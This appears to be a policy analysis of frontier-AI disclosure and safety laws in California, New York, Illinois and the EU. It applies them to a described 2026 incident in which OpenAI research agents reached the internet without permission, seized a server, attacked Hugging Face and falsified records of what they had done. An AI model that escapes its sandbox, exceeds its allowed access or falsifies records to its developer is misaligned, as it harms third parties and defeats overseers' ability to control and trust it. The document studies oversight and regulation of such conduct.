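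A developer loses less by delaying if customers, investors or future employees prefer careful companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can push developers toward safety in this way. He writes that many people Anthropic has hired chose it because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. According to him, those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect.

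Recruits probably do have this kind of influence, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. But Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

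Sam Altman's promise to match Amodei on embedded evaluators is the clearest example of a developer copying a rival's safety practice, but OpenAI's pilots turned out to be much narrower. Competition seems to have worked better on the announcement, which everyone could compare, than on the details, which few customers or recruits would read.

The evidence on investors is weaker. Anthropic's record stock offering shows that investors will buy shares in a company whose chief executive publicly calls for slower progress, but they may have expected large profits anyway. Anthropic's share price was up about 8 percent on the morning Amodei disclosed the delay, but one morning's trading can't show what investors thought of it.

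Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, or refuse to cover those that won't let auditors in. There seems to be no public example of an insurer doing either to a frontier developer over catastrophic risks. Insurance can also protect the people in charge from the cost of their mistakes, as it did for Boeing's directors when they settled with shareholders.

Legal liability would give insurers and investors more reason to care. If a developer had to pay for the harm its models did to strangers, it would get more of the benefit of a delay. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI safety laws, but he does not think liability is enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The largest disasters could cost far more than any developer or insurer could pay, so even a company that expected to lose every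 lawsuit would be too willing to take the risk.

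## What does the law compel a developer to disclose or correct?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only American state with a law in force that required frontier developers to report dangerous incidents. It is doubtful whether the attack counted as a dangerous incident under that law. European rules probably covered it, but the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

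### The rules in four places

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July.

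The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for the most advanced models, and its voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them. The relevant part of the code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reported that the duties would apply from August 2, 2025, and that the Commission could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

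| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
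| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | A summary of any assessment, normally every three months | The same | The same | Part of a report due when a model goes on the market |
| Outside evaluation | The developer describes its approach | The same | A yearly audit | Required before release, with exceptions |
| Correcting a fault | The developer must follow its own safety framework | The same | The same | The developer must not proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable |
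| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, developers must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, and these are small for such large companies. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would risk a $1 million penalty for a violation in California and up to $1.5 billion in the EU.

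### What counts as an incident

California lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

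Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so it matters most for dangers that are still hidden. It is also narrow, because a model that openly ignores its restrictions may not have deceived anyone, and the law counts only very large harms as catastrophes.

The European code covers more kinds of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* observes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting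 unclear, which gives companies some leeway.

### The deadlines applied to the Hugging Face attack

The first message that an agent left on OpenAI's server, on May 12, would not have started a reporting deadline, because a deadline starts only once someone at the company knows about the incident. The table shows when a report on each later discovery would have been due if that discovery had started a deadline. New York's law was not yet in force, so its dates show when reports would be due in a similar case from 2027 onward.

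| What OpenAI learned | Would it have started a clock? | California | New York | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26: agents are sharing a message board and have reached the internet | Probably not | June 10 | May 29 | May 31 |
| June 27: agents are using the server to get into other parts of the network | Possibly in the EU, probably not in the states | July 12 | June 30 | July 2 |
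| July 5: agents have taken control of the server | Possibly | July 20 | July 8 | July 10 |
| July 20: the agents attacked Hugging Face | Almost certainly in the EU, possibly in the states | August 4 | July 23 | July 25 |

OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, before the end of any reporting period that began on July 20. The law could have required an earlier warning to a regulator only if one of the previous discoveries had started a reporting period.

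If the agents' seizure of OpenAI's own server, discovered on July 5, counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach", the European report was due on July 10, the day before the first break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to describe the chain of events and its response. The AI Office might then have asked why the agents seized the server, a question OpenAI had not answered when it restarted the tests. But a company could argue that an incident confined to its own research network was not serious.

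California's fourth category fits the attack better than it fits the early signs. Some agents falsified records of what they had done. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because the test called for hacking its targets, not deceiving OpenAI. The state would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the dangers, but this one caused far less damage than the law's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI may have learned of the falsification only when people examined the records after the attack, which would have moved the deadline further into August.

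The reporting deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident. New York's 72 hours can also begin when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to a summary by IRMI, an insurance education company, so a developer there could not gain time by delaying its own conclusion. Neither rule does much about a company that isn't looking for incidents, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these evaluations. The European code is better here because signatories must track and document relevant information before a serious incident happens.

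### Reports the public cannot see

California exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' protected reports from its public records law. New York and Illinois also keep incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks confidential. In September, Representative Casar asked OpenAI whether it had told any government agency about the attack. OpenAI could have filed a report with California without the public knowing.

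This secrecy makes sense, since a report on how agents escape monitoring could help an attacker. California's emergency office can pass incident reports to lawmakers, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, and must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

But confidentiality also removes the pressure that customers and journalists could apply. Under SB 53, the emergency office can review and forward a report, but it cannot order a company to stop a test. The law also does not require a developer to send the incident report to its own directors, who could stop the test.

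The regular summaries of internal risk cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that the developer has made, so they can leave out an observation that nobody has assessed. The forbidden internet access that the team saw in May would have appeared in a summary only if someone had assessed it. A developer in California can also choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries, while one in New York needs the state office to agree.

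The EU requires more detail, but mainly when a model is released. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory normally has to send the AI Office an unredacted report that explains why the risks are acceptable and how the company has used the model, including to build or test other models. A model kept inside the company does not need such a report, but a near miss involving it is a reason to update the report on a similar model that has been released. On a broad reading, a problem with one of OpenAI's research models could have obliged the company to update its reports on its public models.

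### Outside checks and orders to stop

SB 53 requires a developer to explain in its safety framework how it uses outside evaluators and to disclose, when it releases a model, how far they were involved, but it does not require the developer to hire any. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that lawmakers removed an audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The final version also has lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

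The European code requires independent evaluations before release unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should get a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time to test it. The code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Evaluators must not depend financially on the developer. After release, the developer generally cannot delay publication of outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. These terms are stronger than those Transluce received at OpenAI, but they would not put an outsider inside the company during training.

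Illinois is the first state to require audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its safety framework and the law's disclosure rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result.

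The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting factories in Gujarat chose and paid theirs. The law does not limit how often the developer can rehire the same firm, and the auditor does not have to report to the board. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and security details, and the copy it sends the state is also redacted. The audit should be good at finding gaps between policy and practice, but it will be less useful if the policy itself requires too little.

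The duty to correct faults has the same problem. State laws require a developer to follow its own framework but do not set a level of danger at which it must stop. A California developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European code requires signatories to stop development, release or use when they judge a model's risks unacceptable, and to fix the problem before proceeding, but signatories write the criteria themselves. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the market. No state official has that power under the state laws.

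### OpenAI's two frameworks

If a company faces penalties for breaking its promises, it may promise less. The coalition Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this. Since 2023, OpenAI had published its safety rules in its Preparedness Framework, most recently updated in April 2025. On May 28, 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the one that counts under California law. The coalition calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one.

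| Subject | Preparedness Framework, as Not For Private Gain describes it | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models used inside the company | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
| A model that becomes too dangerous | OpenAI stops further development at a critical level of ability | OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk |
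| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them |
| The Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification |

The coalition is right about most of the wording. The new text does imply that a model must pose acceptable risk to be approved for continued development, but this is weaker than a promise to stop. It also seems to fall short of the European code, which explicitly covers development. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its European framework, so the full version may contain a firmer commitment.

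In other respects the new framework is broader. For example, it covers harmful manipulation and sets out how staff should investigate incidents and decide whether to report them. It also requires OpenAI to present important changes to the directors on its Safety and Security Committee and on the board of its Irish subsidiary.

OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. On this account, the newer document translates parts of the Preparedness Framework into regulators' terms. OpenAI's pause in some of Astra's training and testing gives this some support, so the company may be following both frameworks. But if OpenAI had continued that work, California would have had a weaker case, because the promise to stop development is in the Preparedness Framework, which the company did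 not designate.

SB 53 offers a partial remedy by forbidding developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the older framework when it was not, the attorney general could sue, though OpenAI could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

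Even the narrower document contains claims that an investigator could check. In it, OpenAI wrote that it runs models in a sandbox "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. OpenAI published this claim about two days after a team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The words "by default" allow for failures, but California could reasonably ask whether staff were following the framework when they restarted the tests in July.

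### Bills, proposals and the White House Accord

California may add a system in which outside bodies, called independent verification organizations, check AI developers. The state legislature had passed a bill on these organizations, SB 813, by early September 2026, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The bill then needed Governor Gavin Newsom's signature.

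*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. OpenAI's research models would have escaped this check, because the company did not plan to release them.
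- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It comes closest to addressing hidden dangers, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body to investigate AI incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that the body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena note that the only people known to have examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. An investigator with these powers could have asked who approved the restart on July 7, a question OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded. Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations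 only after clear triggers. To catch dangers early, those triggers would have to include near misses as well as completed attacks.

Federal policy is mostly voluntary for now. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. Six companies later promised to hire external auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The accord's deadline falls a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

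The accord could therefore produce audits sooner than any American law, but it has no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. State law could make the promise more binding. A company that wrote the audit into its safety framework would have to carry it out, and a company that misled the public about an audit of its catastrophic risks could face a lawsuit in California. OpenAI's choice of "may solicit" suggests that companies will be reluctant to commit to audits in their frameworks.

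### Should the law require more?

Under voluntary oversight, a company decides how to test its own models, what level of risk is acceptable and what outsiders learn. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026), who works for Public Citizen, concludes from the attack that this approach has failed. Branch wants mandatory incident reports, independent assessments and government authority to intervene. The commercial argument for legal requirements may be even stronger, because a rule that stops every developer removes most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone.

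Some developers also want federal rules. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on what state safety laws have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls this approach "reverse federalism". A single federal law would spare companies from following several state laws, so OpenAI's support does not mean it would accept stricter duties.

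The prospect of companies facing a patchwork of different rules is not yet a very persuasive objection to state action, though Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) raise the concern in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on these laws, expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois law. A company can meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest. The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious difficulty, and the firm expects it to limit developers' choices at first.

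Governments may also lack the staff to use the information they receive. The experts who led drafting of the European safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They designed the rules for about five to 15 companies, but warned that the AI Act's computing power threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Officials who had to read reports on all of them might miss an important one.

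The best objection to penalties is that they encourage companies to promise little and avoid finding out too much. OpenAI's two frameworks are some evidence that companies promise little. But the objection applies mainly to laws that enforce whatever a company chooses to write. Lawmakers could instead set minimum commitments that a company could not remove by editing its framework, such as monitoring every internal test of a model that can hack.

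They could also require earlier reports. For example, a rule could give a developer 72 hours to tell both its board and a regulator whenever a model gained network access that the company had forbidden. Under that rule, OpenAI's report would have been due around May 29, six weeks before the attack. The rule would produce many reports about harmless mistakes, so a short notice should be enough unless the company could not explain what had happened.
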